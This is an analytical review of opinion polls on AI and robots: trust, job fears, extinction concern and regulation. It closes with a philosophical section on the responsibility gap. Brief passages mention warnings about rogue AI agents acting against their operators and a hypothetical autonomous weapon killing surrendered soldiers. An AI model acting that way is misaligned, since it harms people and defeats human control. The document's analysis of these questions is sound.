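| Good for society because they help people | 76% | 72% | 68% | 63% |
| Require careful management | 91% | 89% | 88% | 84% |
| Steal people's jobs | 70% | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| Will destroy more jobs than they create | – | – | 74% | 66% |

The decline seems to stop in the first row, possibly because the question changed. In 2024 interviewers asked how people perceived robots and AI "in the workplace", and gave as examples automatic supermarket tills and robots that operate alongside a surgeon. Someone who disliked AI in her private life could still have answered positively. The Commission mentions the change of wording but still calls opinion broadly stable since 2017.

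Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026), in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, use this question to compare Denmark, where the positive share rose by 4 points to 86%, with Romania, where it fell by 4 points to 55%. They disregard differences smaller than about 3 points, the margin of error for one national sample. But the margin for a change between two samples is larger, about 3.2 points for Denmark and 4.3 for Romania. The Romanian fall could therefore be due to chance, and the Danish rise only just exceeds its margin. Neither margin allows for any effect of the new wording.

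The statement that robots and AI are good for society allows a better comparison, because the wording in both surveys tied the benefit to helping people with their jobs and daily tasks at home. Agreement fell 8 points in the five years to 2017 and another 5 in the seven years after. The decline had slowed, but the 5-point drop is still far more than chance would produce in samples of this size. Britain's departure from the EU cannot explain that drop, because Britons made up only about an eighth of the EU's population and their agreement would have had to be some 40 points higher than everyone else's.

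In 2024, interviewers read out a longer introduction before asking any of these questions, and it mentioned software that monitors workers. This could account for some of the fall.

The largest declines also shifted from the Nordic countries to central and eastern Europe. Agreement that robots and AI are good for society fell by 14 points in Bulgaria, 13 in Romania and 12 in Czechia, while it was unchanged in Finland and rose by 7 points in Malta.

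The share of Europeans who expected robots and AI to destroy more jobs than they create fell by 8 points, whereas a general worsening of attitudes would predict a rise. The share fell in 25 of the 27 countries, and it fell most in Germany, by 19 points. Germans make up nearly a fifth of the EU's population, so Germany alone contributed between 3 and 4 of the 8 points.

Germany was also one of five countries where interviewers could question people by video in 2024. People who agree to video interviews are probably more at ease with technology than others, which may have exaggerated the German change. But Spain and the Netherlands had no video interviews, and their shares fell by 15 points each.

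Between 2017 and 2024, agreement with every repeated statement fell, whether the statement was favourable to the technology or not. People may have become less sure of the technology's benefits and less afraid for jobs, but the same pattern would appear if they had become less inclined to agree with whatever an interviewer read out. This is another reason for caution about both the gloomier and the more hopeful findings. The questions about the effect of digital technologies avoid that problem because they offered a choice between positive and negative. The share who saw a negative effect on society rose by 8 points to 33%, but changes in the wording make the size of that rise unreliable.

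Most likely, belief in the social benefit of robots and AI kept falling until 2024, though more slowly, while fear for jobs eased. Comfort with having a robot beside them had fallen more than any other measure by 2017, but it is unknown whether people became more comfortable after that, because the 2024 survey did not repeat the comfort scales.

### General approval and particular uses in 2024

The gap between Europeans' opinion of the technology in general and their opinion of particular uses was as wide in 2024 as it had been for robots. Although 62% viewed robots and AI at work positively, only 36% approved of using digital technologies, including AI, to select job applicants, 31% to monitor workers and 16% to dismiss them automatically. Improving workers' safety was the most popular use, at 67%. *Beyond Positive Response Rates*, a reanalysis of the survey, relates these differences to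 how much authority the software has over a decision.

People's general view of robots and AI is a poor guide to whether they accept a specific use. In Denmark, 86% viewed robots and AI at work favourably, the highest share in the EU, yet only 19% approved of using digital technologies to monitor workers and 2% of using them to dismiss people automatically. In Poland, 33% approved of automatic dismissal.

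Summaries of the survey are also sometimes imprecise about what a question covered. Verian, the company that conducted the survey, writes that 62% believe AI improves quality of life, but the question was about the most recent digital technologies including AI, a category that also covered smartphones and video calls.

*Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU* (2024) reports a survey of 1,092 people, who rated triage (sorting patients by urgency) and refusing people entry as the least acceptable functions for these robots. The survey was separate from the Eurobarometer, so it cannot show whether comfort with care robots has changed since 2017.

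### Surveys on AI alone, to 2026

A different Eurobarometer series, on science and technology, suggests that hopes for AI declined. In 2021, 61% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on "our way of life" over the next 20 years, according to a Commission release reprinted in India Education Diary's *Europeans strongly support science and technology according to new Eurobarometer survey*. In autumn 2024, Verian found 55% expecting a positive effect and 35% a negative one. The gap between surveys is shorter in this series than in the one on robots and work, and the question is about AI without mentioning robots. But respondents had to predict the distant future, so they could be less hopeful about the 2040s and still be content with the AI they use now.

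More recent Eurobarometers have moved on to use and regulation. Agence Europe's *Despite fears related to inequalities and AI use* (2025) reports that in May 2025, 54% of respondents to a survey on digital education thought AI could bring both benefits and risks, but this doesn't show which they thought greater. *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, from the EU's open-data portal data.europa.eu, includes 2025 figures on AI use but still relies on the 2024 survey for public attitudes.

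In the February and March 2026 survey on the EU's digital policy, about 40% of respondents used generative AI, which produces text or images, at least weekly (HTN, *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*, 2026), and 80% wanted AI development to be carefully regulated to ensure safety, even if this constrained developers (European Commission, *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans*, 2026).

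The difference between that 80% and the 84% who wanted careful management in 2024 does not show that Europeans had relaxed, because the 2026 question named a drawback that respondents had to accept and the earlier one did not. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* reports that 74% of respondents to the 2026 survey also supported EU companies developing European-owned AI tools, so support for regulation does not imply opposition to the technology.

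## Fear of AI and what people are afraid of

Some polls measure general concern about AI, while others measure fear of particular harms, such as unemployment or human extinction. In the United States, general concern has stayed level since 2023, but fear of job losses from AI has grown.

### General concern rose once, in 2023

McClain and Park report the full series of responses to Pew Research Center's question about whether AI in daily life makes Americans more concerned or more excited.

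| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally both | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the first months after ChatGPT's release. During that time, the "equally both" group shrank by 10 points and the more-excited group by 5. The more-concerned share has since stayed between 50% and 52%, a variation that could be due to chance. The more-excited share halved over the whole period but has also hardly changed since 2023.

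The share can stay level while worry grows, because the question measures only which feeling is stronger. Someone who was a little uneasy in 2023 and badly frightened in 2026 would give the same answer in both years. Using a different question, YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. That rise is too large to be chance in samples of about 1,100, although the samples were opt-in. YouGov (2026) found little further change, with the share at 46% the following spring. Quinnipiac University's polls, which use probability samples, also found little movement in 2026. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September.

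Young adults are the main exception to the plateau. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI (Stan, 2026, *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*). According to a Chinese news report on the same survey, this was the first time a majority of the age group felt this way, though it used to be the most hopeful about AI (凤凰网, 2026, *美国年轻人对AI态度大转弯*).

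The 55% figure for adults under 30 is too close to the 52% for all adults to show that the young are now more worried than everyone else. Adults under 30 are about a fifth of the adult population, so a survey of 3,488 people includes roughly 700 of them, which gives their figure a margin of error of nearly 4 points.

YouGov's spring 2026 survey even found less concern among the young. Asked to choose one or more words for their feelings about advances in AI, 39% of those under 30 chose "concerned", compared with 53% of those 65 and over, and 22% chose "excited", compared with 5%. But opt-in samples are least accurate for people under 30, and choosing words from a list differs from deciding which of two feelings is stronger. In the same survey, 44% of each age group expected AI to have negative effects on society. The safest reading is that young Americans have lost their earlier optimism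 and now worry about as much as older Americans do.

### Hope and worry in the same person

More than a third of Americans tell Pew that they are equally concerned and excited about AI. Some may be choosing the middle answer to avoid thinking about the question, but other surveys suggest that many people do feel both.

In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans thought that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% thought it would have valuable ones. These shares add up to 121.2%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 21% expected both kinds of outcome. Likewise, 59.4% agreed that AI would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed" and 65.9% that it would let humanity push beyond its current limits, so at least a quarter agreed with both. Both overlaps are minimums, and the true figures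 could be much larger.

People can consistently be both hopeful and worried about AI because it has many uses. A nurse may be glad that software finds tumours early and still worry that her son will not find a first job. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in a September 2026 poll that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but concerned that it may take jobs.

People are also more pessimistic about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society, while 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. The share expecting positive effects was 31% in both cases.

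Pew asks people for one overall answer, while YouGov let them choose several words from a list of feelings. Respondents chose nearly three words each on average. The most common was "cautious", at 54%, followed by "concerned" at 47% and "skeptical" at 38%. Only 23% chose "scared", the same share as chose "hopeful".

### Jobs

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, while their general concern about AI has stayed level. In June 2026, 71% of adults told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more jobs, as 凤凰网 reports. The share expecting fewer jobs rose more among younger adults, from 61% to 73% for those under 30 and from 66% to 74% for those aged 30 to 49.

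A retired person may expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without worrying about it. Questions about people's own work come closer to measuring fear, and the answers to these have barely changed. In YouGov's surveys, 35% of American workers were concerned in July 2023 that they could lose their job, hours or pay because of AI. The share was 35% in March 2024, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in spring 2026. This is one of the few repeated measures available, as most surveys of opinion on AI give only a snapshot, according to Our World in Data, which charts a YouGov series on workers' worries about automation.

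In the spring 2026 survey, worry about AI's effect on work was less common when the questions were more personal. Among all adults, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Among people with jobs, 41% expected fewer jobs in their own industry, and 36% were concerned about their own job, hours or salary. Only 2% of adults reported that they had already lost work or pay because of AI.

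Some respondents may be too confident about their own prospects, but the answers could also all be right. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be correct, and most workers would still keep theirs. This could also explain why young people have become so much more pessimistic, since someone looking for a first job depends on vacancies, while an established worker mainly needs to keep the job she has.

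Workers' forecasts for their own industry have been much less steady than their personal worries. The share expecting AI to reduce jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% by spring 2026. About 500 people answered this question in the latest survey. If the earlier groups were of similar size, a change of more than roughly 6 points is unlikely to be due to chance, and both changes were larger than that. No obvious improvement in the technology or the labour market explains why workers became so much calmer by mid-2025 and then worried again, so the result of a single survey on this question is weak evidence of a trend.

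### Misuse by people and loss of control

Unemployment is not the harm that worries Americans most. In spring 2026, YouGov asked each survey respondent about ten possible effects of AI, chosen at random from a list of 15, so about 730 people judged each one. It asked the whole sample a separate question about human extinction. The table shows some of the results.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
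|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
| Political propaganda | 56% | 74% |
| Erosion of personal privacy | 54% | 81% |
| Power concentrated in technology companies | 46% | 74% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 37% | 65% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 45% |

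At least 65% of respondents were concerned about every item except extinction. People readily agree that a bad thing is worrying, so the share who were "very concerned" is a better guide to priorities. Deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings of real people or events, came first. People make and spread them, as they do propaganda, and many respondents will have seen examples.

Concern about these harms also seems to have levelled off. Between March and June 2025, YouGov found five-point rises in the shares of people who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, loss of creativity and less face-to-face contact. Each rise is small enough to be chance, and YouGov picked out the items that had gone up. By spring 2026, all four figures were within one point of their June 2025 levels.

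Fear of "loss of control" can be about people handing over decisions they ought to make themselves, or about an AI system acting against the wishes of the people running it. The high score for "less human oversight" concerns the first fear, and it fits people's stated reluctance to delegate decisions in medicine, hiring and war.

In September 2026, after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, Quinnipiac University asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Misuse by humans concerned 52% more, while 33% chose agents and 12% gave no opinion. Brian O'Neill of Quinnipiac concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse.

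That describes the ranking correctly, but a forced-choice question does not measure how strong either fear is, because someone terrified of both has to pick one. CBS News, which did not make people choose, found the same month that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. And the third of the public that put autonomous agents ahead of human criminals and governments is a large share for a danger few people have experienced.

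Many Americans accept one premise of that fear. In YouGov's spring survey, 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so, while 27% thought this unlikely. Fewer than 54% were concerned that AI would end the human race.

### Extinction

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race", and it asked another 1,989 that November. The late 2024 result comes from MarketingProfs, a marketing news site, and the results after that come from later YouGov surveys.

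| Date | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 18% | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 16% | 43% |
| March to April 2026 | 18% | 45% |

Fear of extinction fell by 7 points between late 2023 and late 2024, about twice what chance would explain, and then recovered, so it did not rise overall during these three years. Pew's measure of general concern hardly changed, from 52% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. People may have become less afraid of extinction as they got used to chatbots, and more afraid again as AI improved, but the series cannot confirm either explanation.

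The series also starts in the middle of the jump in general concern, too late to show whether fear of extinction jumped at the same time. It apparently did in Britain, where the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival rose by 10 points in 2023, after six years of tracking (YouGov, 2023).

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% of them very concerned. YouGov's figure in the spring was 45%, but much of the difference comes from the wording of the questions. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, while YouGov asked about the possibility that it "will cause the end of the human race", which a person can doubt while still believing that AI might be a threat.

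How the polls treated undecided people also matters. In YouGov's survey, 18% answered "not sure", while about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. If YouGov's undecided respondents had split like everyone else, its figure would have been 54%. That would account for 9 of the 28 points between the polls, before any effect of wording, sampling or the news.

YouGov's own figures are better evidence of a recent rise. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned by September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives stayed almost level at 44%. If liberals are about three in ten adults, their change alone would raise the national figure by nearly 6 points. The national figure was no higher in spring 2026 than in 2023, so much of the rise probably came after spring 2026.

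Fear of extinction from AI probably grew in 2026 while general concern stayed flat, but the growth began recently and its size is uncertain. Quinnipiac's question on AI's harm and good in daily life got almost the same result in September as in March. Pew's latest reading of general concern is from June, before the September warnings.

### What a "concerned" answer amounts to

Respondents can interpret "concerned about the possibility" as asking either how worried they are, given how likely they think the event is, or how bad they think the event would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably answer "very concerned" because everyone would die. Another person might answer "not very concerned" even though she thinks extinction is far more likely, because she expects it to happen long after her death.

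Fewer people think AI is likely to cause human extinction than are concerned about the possibility. In a poll from May and June 2026 reported by The Argument, a US magazine, about a quarter of voters thought extinction was likely, while 45% of people in YouGov's spring survey were concerned about it. The difference suggests that many concerned people regard extinction as a remote danger.

Headlines can blur the difference between fearing AI and judging it to be a risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on the same day as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which describes about two-thirds of respondents as seeing a moderate risk. The articles probably concern the same poll. If so, "fear" in the first headline refers to a judgement about risk, and a person can judge a risk to be moderate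 without feeling afraid.

Few people think of AI first when they think about human extinction. When researchers asked British adults in an open question to name the three things most likely to cause it in the next 100 years, an estimated 9% named AI. Climate change came up in 58% of answers and nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction in 42%. American surveys gave people lists of causes to consider, but the results were similar. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes, the most common choices were nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%).

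Some of the concern may not be specific to AI. In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans how they felt about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned when the question named AI. The 4-point difference is within the margin of error, and since AI is a technology, nobody should be more worried about AI than about technology as a whole. Either most people who worry about a deadly technology already have AI in mind, or about four in ten Americans will express concern about almost any technological catastrophe a pollster describes.

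AI also ranks low among political priorities. In the poll reported by The Argument, only 6% of voters put it among their top two issues, though a quarter thought extinction likely. Those who thought so may not have meant it literally, or they may think extinction is distant or that no politician they could vote for would prevent it.

Fear seems to have little effect on whether people use AI. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose sharply after 2024, while the share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI stayed level. Young adults have lost their optimism but are still the most likely to have used AI. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 73% of those under 30 had used it, compared with 52% of those 65 and over. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that about half of people in Britain also use AI every week despite worries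 about privacy and trust, although King's College London (2026) found that 48% would rather avoid it.

Among individuals, however, use and attitudes are related. In June 2025, 51% of Americans who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society and 27% a negative one, compared with 26% and 47% of all Americans. Worried people may avoid AI, or using it may reassure them, and a survey that questions each person once cannot separate these explanations. Familiarity does not seem to reduce fear of extinction, though. In late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents.

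People's continued use of AI is weak evidence that their fears are insincere. Many have little choice about using it, because employers, schools and search engines have built it into things they already use. Avoiding chatbots would also not protect a worker from automation or a voter from deepfakes.

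## Trust in AI systems, in the companies and in regulators

Trust is the willingness to rely on something, and a person can trust an AI system, the company that runs it or a regulator without trusting the other two. If a woman asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together and acts on the answer, she trusts the system's output. If she types in her medical history, she also trusts the company that runs the chatbot. If she assumes that somebody would have stopped the company from selling a dangerous product, she trusts a regulator. A headline about "trust in AI" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these the poll asked about.

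Dreksler and colleagues explain that researchers measure trust by asking how far people think somebody is reliable, competent or acting with integrity. For example, a person might doubt a chatbot's competence because it makes mistakes, and a company's integrity because it is selling a product.

Distrust is also different from fear. A student who catches a chatbot inventing references will distrust it without fearing it. A translator may fear AI because she trusts its translations and expects her clients to trust them too.

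People can rely more on AI systems while saying they trust them less, because their decision to use a system also depends on how serious a mistake would be, how easily they could spot one and what else they could use. If chatbots get better at drafting letters while news outlets run more stories about their errors, more people may use them even as fewer say they trust them.

### Trust in what AI systems produce

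*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the third in a series of surveys on people's willingness to trust AI systems. The series covered five countries in 2020, 17 in 2022 and 47 from November 2024 to mid-January 2025. The latest survey sampled more than 48,000 people from online research panels, about 1,000 per country.

The University of Melbourne published the study with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI. The university's researchers led the design, data collection and analysis, but KPMG has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies need help to make their AI trustworthy.

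Only 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI systems, although 66% used AI regularly and 83% expected it to bring a wide range of benefits, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes more than half of people as "unwilling to trust AI". That share seems to include everyone who did not say they were willing, so some may have had no firm view.

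The worldwide averages cannot show whether trust changed, because the later survey added 30 countries to the 17 surveyed in 2022. Suppose that willingness to trust fell by 5 points in each of the original 17, while the new countries averaged 10 points above the 2022 average. The worldwide average would then rise by more than 4 points, even though trust had fallen in every country surveyed twice. Differences between countries are large enough for this to matter. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) charts trust in AI and use of AI at work, and India and Nigeria rank highest on both, with Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic far below them.

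A comparison of only the 17 countries in both surveys found that people had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it, even as more of them used it. This is the best evidence that trust in the systems themselves has fallen. But ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, so respondents in 2022 and 2024 were very unlikely to have the same technology in mind. Two surveys also cannot show when trust fell between them. It may have fallen quickly, since Ipsos (2026), a yearly survey that now covers 32 countries, found a sudden shift in attitudes between 2022 and 2023 and little change afterwards.

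Online panels are a weak guide to opinion in countries where many people are offline. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that when Pew Research Center interviewed people in person in early 2025, fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little about AI. Indians who answer online questionnaires about AI are therefore unusual, and probably more enthusiastic about it than most.

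### Britain's tracker of attitudes to data and AI

The British government ran a series of surveys between late 2021 and the summer of 2024. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports the fourth wave. Each wave questioned more than 4,000 adults online and, by telephone, about 200 people with very little experience of digital technology.

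The tracker's main question on trust is about how far people trust various organisations to act in their best interest, and does not mention AI. In 2024, 85% of the online sample trusted the National Health Service (NHS), 76% academic researchers, 67% regulators, 38% the Government and 33% social media companies. "Regulators" could mean the bodies that oversee banks or water companies, so the 67% reflects trust in regulators in general, which may not extend to one that oversees AI.

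Trust in the Government rose from 31% in 2023 to 38% in 2024. Interviewing for the 2024 wave began on 15 July, eleven days after a general election brought a new party to power. The election is a more likely cause of the rise than anything ministers had done about data or AI. Trust in social media companies did not change.

DSIT also ran an experiment on what makes people comfortable with sharing personal data. Respondents chose between pairs of invented schemes, each with an organisation that would share the data, another that would receive it, a purpose and a safeguard. When the data were anonymous, the two organisations accounted for 73% of the influence on people's choices, the safeguard for 15% and the purpose for 12%. The results were almost the same when the data could identify individuals. NHS services raised support for a scheme the most, and big technology companies lowered it the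 most.

Trust in an organisation apparently matters much more than the rules it promises to follow. The experiment may exaggerate the difference, because almost everyone in Britain has an opinion of the NHS, while few people have an opinion about time limits on data access. Respondents also had to choose one of the two schemes, so those who would have refused both could not say so.

In a larger survey that began in November 2025, DSIT wrote to randomly chosen addresses and received usable answers from 30,698 people by the end of March 2026 (DSIT, 2026). When asked whom they trusted to keep personal data safe, 73% named the NHS, 60% government departments, 35% big technology companies and 18% social media companies.

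These figures cannot be used to extend the tracker's series. In 2024, 60% of the tracker's online sample had used a chatbot in the previous three months, while in the new survey 59% had used generative AI, a broader category. It is more likely that the tracker overstated use in 2024, because it questioned its main sample online, than that use in Britain had stopped growing.

### Trust in AI companies

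Pew asked Americans the same questions about companies and government in August 2024 and February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results, and the table shows them alongside Pew's figures for chatbot use. "At least some confidence" combines the answers "a great deal", "quite a bit" and "some".

| Share of US adults | August 2024 | February 2026 |
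|---|---|---|
| Use AI chatbots | 33% | 49% |
| At least some confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 32% | 33% |
| At least some confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 29% | 25% |

The share of people with little or no confidence in companies was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, while chatbot use rose by almost half over the 18 months between the two surveys. Democrats and Republicans had similar views of the companies in 2024, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence in them.

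In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 24% of Americans had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had "not so much" or none. Forty-five percent had none, more than twice the 21% who told Pew in February that they had no confidence in the companies.

The two polls do not show that trust collapsed between February and September, because their questions and answer options differed. Quinnipiac asked about the people who run the companies, and many Americans may think worse of a famous billionaire than of the company that makes their chatbot. Pew offered five answers with "some" in the middle, plus "not sure", while Quinnipiac offered four answers with no middle. The September warnings about rogue AI agents, which came before Quinnipiac's poll, may also have lowered trust, but the two polls cannot separate that effect from the effect of the wording.

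Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) drew on surveys from both sides of the Atlantic and concluded that people trust the makers of AI even less than AI itself. That depends on what people are trusting the AI to do. The share who trust the leaders of AI companies (24%) is about half the share worldwide who are willing to trust AI systems (46%), but about twice the share of Americans who told YouGov in July 2026 that they trusted AI to make ethical decisions (11%).

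### Trust in regulators

In the spring of 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the EU, China, the United States and their own country to regulate AI effectively. The table shows the median, or middle, figure across the countries, so India and Greece count equally despite their very different populations.

| Trust to regulate AI effectively | A lot or some | Not much or none | Not sure |
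|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | 12% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 11% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% |

The share of respondents who trusted their own country to regulate AI ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. Poushter and colleagues found that people who viewed the EU, the United States or China favourably were also more likely to trust it on AI. Of the three, the EU had passed the most comprehensive AI law, but few respondents can have compared the laws. In many countries, supporters and opponents of the government differed over whether to trust their own country. The answers probably reflect people's opinions of these governments more than their views on AI regulation.

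American opinion supports that reading. In August 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under a Republican president, the share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. These changes partly offset each other, so the national figure rose only from 62% to 67%.

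Pew's wording also affects how much trust Americans seem to have. In March 2025, 44% trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively, but only 29% had at least some confidence in "the U.S. government" to do so seven months earlier, and only 25% did eleven months later. Opinion is unlikely to have risen 15 points and then fallen 19. People may think better of their country than of its government. The answer scales also differed, as "some" was the second-highest of four levels of trust in the question about "the U.S." but the middle of five levels of confidence in the question about its government.

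Pew's next international survey covered 37 countries (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Pew questioned more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). The newspaper names Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem among the places where people trusted China more than its rivals to regulate AI.

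None of those places was in the 2025 survey, so their answers cannot show that China has gained trust. In 2025, people in Indonesia and South Africa already trusted China more than the United States. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from China's state broadcaster CGTN, has a headline that suggests a worldwide lead. Its summary refers to 12 countries and regions, about a third of those Pew surveyed, which are apparently the places where China came first.

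People who distrust regulators may still want regulation. In the 47-country study, 70% thought AI needed regulation, but only 43% considered the current rules adequate, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Someone who distrusts Congress can consistently support such standards, particularly if they expect independent experts to write them.

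### Why use grew without trust

Pew changed its question about chatbot use between 2024 and 2026, but this probably doesn't explain the 16-point rise in use among Americans. According to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, the 2024 survey asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, while the 2026 survey asked everyone whether they "ever use" one. People who had tried a chatbot once and given up should have answered yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the change may hide some of the growth. The share of Americans who said, in answer to a separate question, that they interacted with AI at least several times a day also rose over the same period, from 27% to 36%.

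Use of AI and distrust of it might both be high because the people who use it and the people who distrust it are different people. Distrust does keep some people away from chatbots. Among Americans who do not use them, 45% told Pew that a major reason was that they did not trust chatbots to give accurate information, and another 30% called this a minor reason.

But this cannot be the whole explanation. In February 2026, 49% of Americans used chatbots, while only 33% had at least some confidence in AI companies. Even if every confident person used chatbots, at least 16% of adults, or about a third of all users, used them without that confidence.

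In DSIT's latest survey of British adults, 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months and 74% saw inaccurate information as a risk of AI. At least 33% must therefore be in both groups, which is more than half of the users. Seeing a risk of error is milder than distrusting the output, but these users at least know that the answers may be wrong.

Political differences also suggest that confidence in institutions has little to do with whether people use chatbots. Democrats are 12 percentage points more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in AI companies and 13 points more likely to lack confidence in the government's regulation of AI. Yet 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans use chatbots. Other differences between the parties' supporters, such as age or education, might be masking a small effect of confidence on use.

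People can use an AI system they distrust if they check its output, as a programmer does by running code that a chatbot wrote, but checking explains only part of the gap between use and trust. In the 47-country study, 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These figures don't measure how often this happened, since a single instance was enough for a yes. Still, a person who acts on an answer without checking it is trusting that answer, even if she tells a pollster that she distrusts AI in general.

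Much of what people do with AI requires little trust. Of British users who answered online, 65% used generative AI to save time and 55% to get ideas. Someone who asks for ten possible titles for a talk can ignore nine bad ones. Among American chatbot users, 61% said chatbots made them more productive and 9% said less productive. A low need for trust explains other uses less well, because 86% of American users search for information with chatbots and 42% ask for medical advice, where a wrong answer can do harm.

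Some people have little choice about using AI. Search engines show AI summaries at the top of results to people who never asked for them. In February 2026, 60% of Americans said they read these summaries, while 49% used chatbots. In a 2026 poll by the research company Public First, reported by the technology news site TNW, most people who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, perhaps because they had found nothing else as good. But a lack of alternatives cannot explain chatbot use in general, since about half of American adults don't use chatbots.

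Use of AI grew without trust, probably mainly because it was useful for low-risk tasks, but also because companies built it into products people already had. None of these surveys followed the same people over time, so they cannot show whether using AI changed anyone's trust in it.

The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* treats public trust as a way to speed up adoption. Growth so far gives little support to that idea, but trust may matter more for people who have not yet started. Among Americans who do not use chatbots, 67% say they are unlikely to begin within a year. Some doubt the accuracy of chatbots, and 54% give worry about their personal information as a major reason for not using them. A more trustworthy company could do something about both concerns, but the most common major reason, at 60%, is lack of interest.

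## Whom people hold responsible when a machine does harm

People who use an AI system without trusting the company behind it may still expect someone to answer for any harm it does. Whom they hold responsible depends partly on which of several meanings they give the word "responsible".

Suppose a delivery robot runs into a cyclist and breaks her arm. The robot caused the injury, but a patch of ice could have done the same, and nobody would think the ice did wrong. Blame is the judgement that an agent did wrong and deserves criticism for it. An engineer who skipped a test of the robot's brakes might deserve blame. The head of the delivery company may have to answer for the accident, by explaining it and making sure it doesn't happen again, even if she had never heard of the test. The company may also be legally liable, meaning a court can order it to pay. In many countries the maker of a defective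 product owes compensation even if nobody was careless, so a company can be liable without deserving blame.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that an autonomous weapon could commit a war crime for which nobody deserves the blame. If a weapon built to learn from experience killed soldiers who had surrendered, its designers could have neither controlled nor predicted what it did. The officer who sent it into battle would not have chosen the target. The weapon would have, but punishing a machine seems pointless. Sparrow held that somebody must be able to stand trial for a war crime, and concluded that armies should not use weapons that make this impossible. Philosophers call the problem a responsibility gap, and it could arise with any machine whose makers and users cannot foresee what it will do.

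Other philosophers reply that people would share responsibility for these killings, as they always have in war. An officer who deploys a weapon she knows to be unpredictable is gambling with other people's lives and can deserve blame for it. On this view, people who build and use autonomous weapons need more foresight and competence. The two sides disagree about whether a person must be able to foresee roughly what the machine would do before she deserves blame, or only that it might do something terrible.

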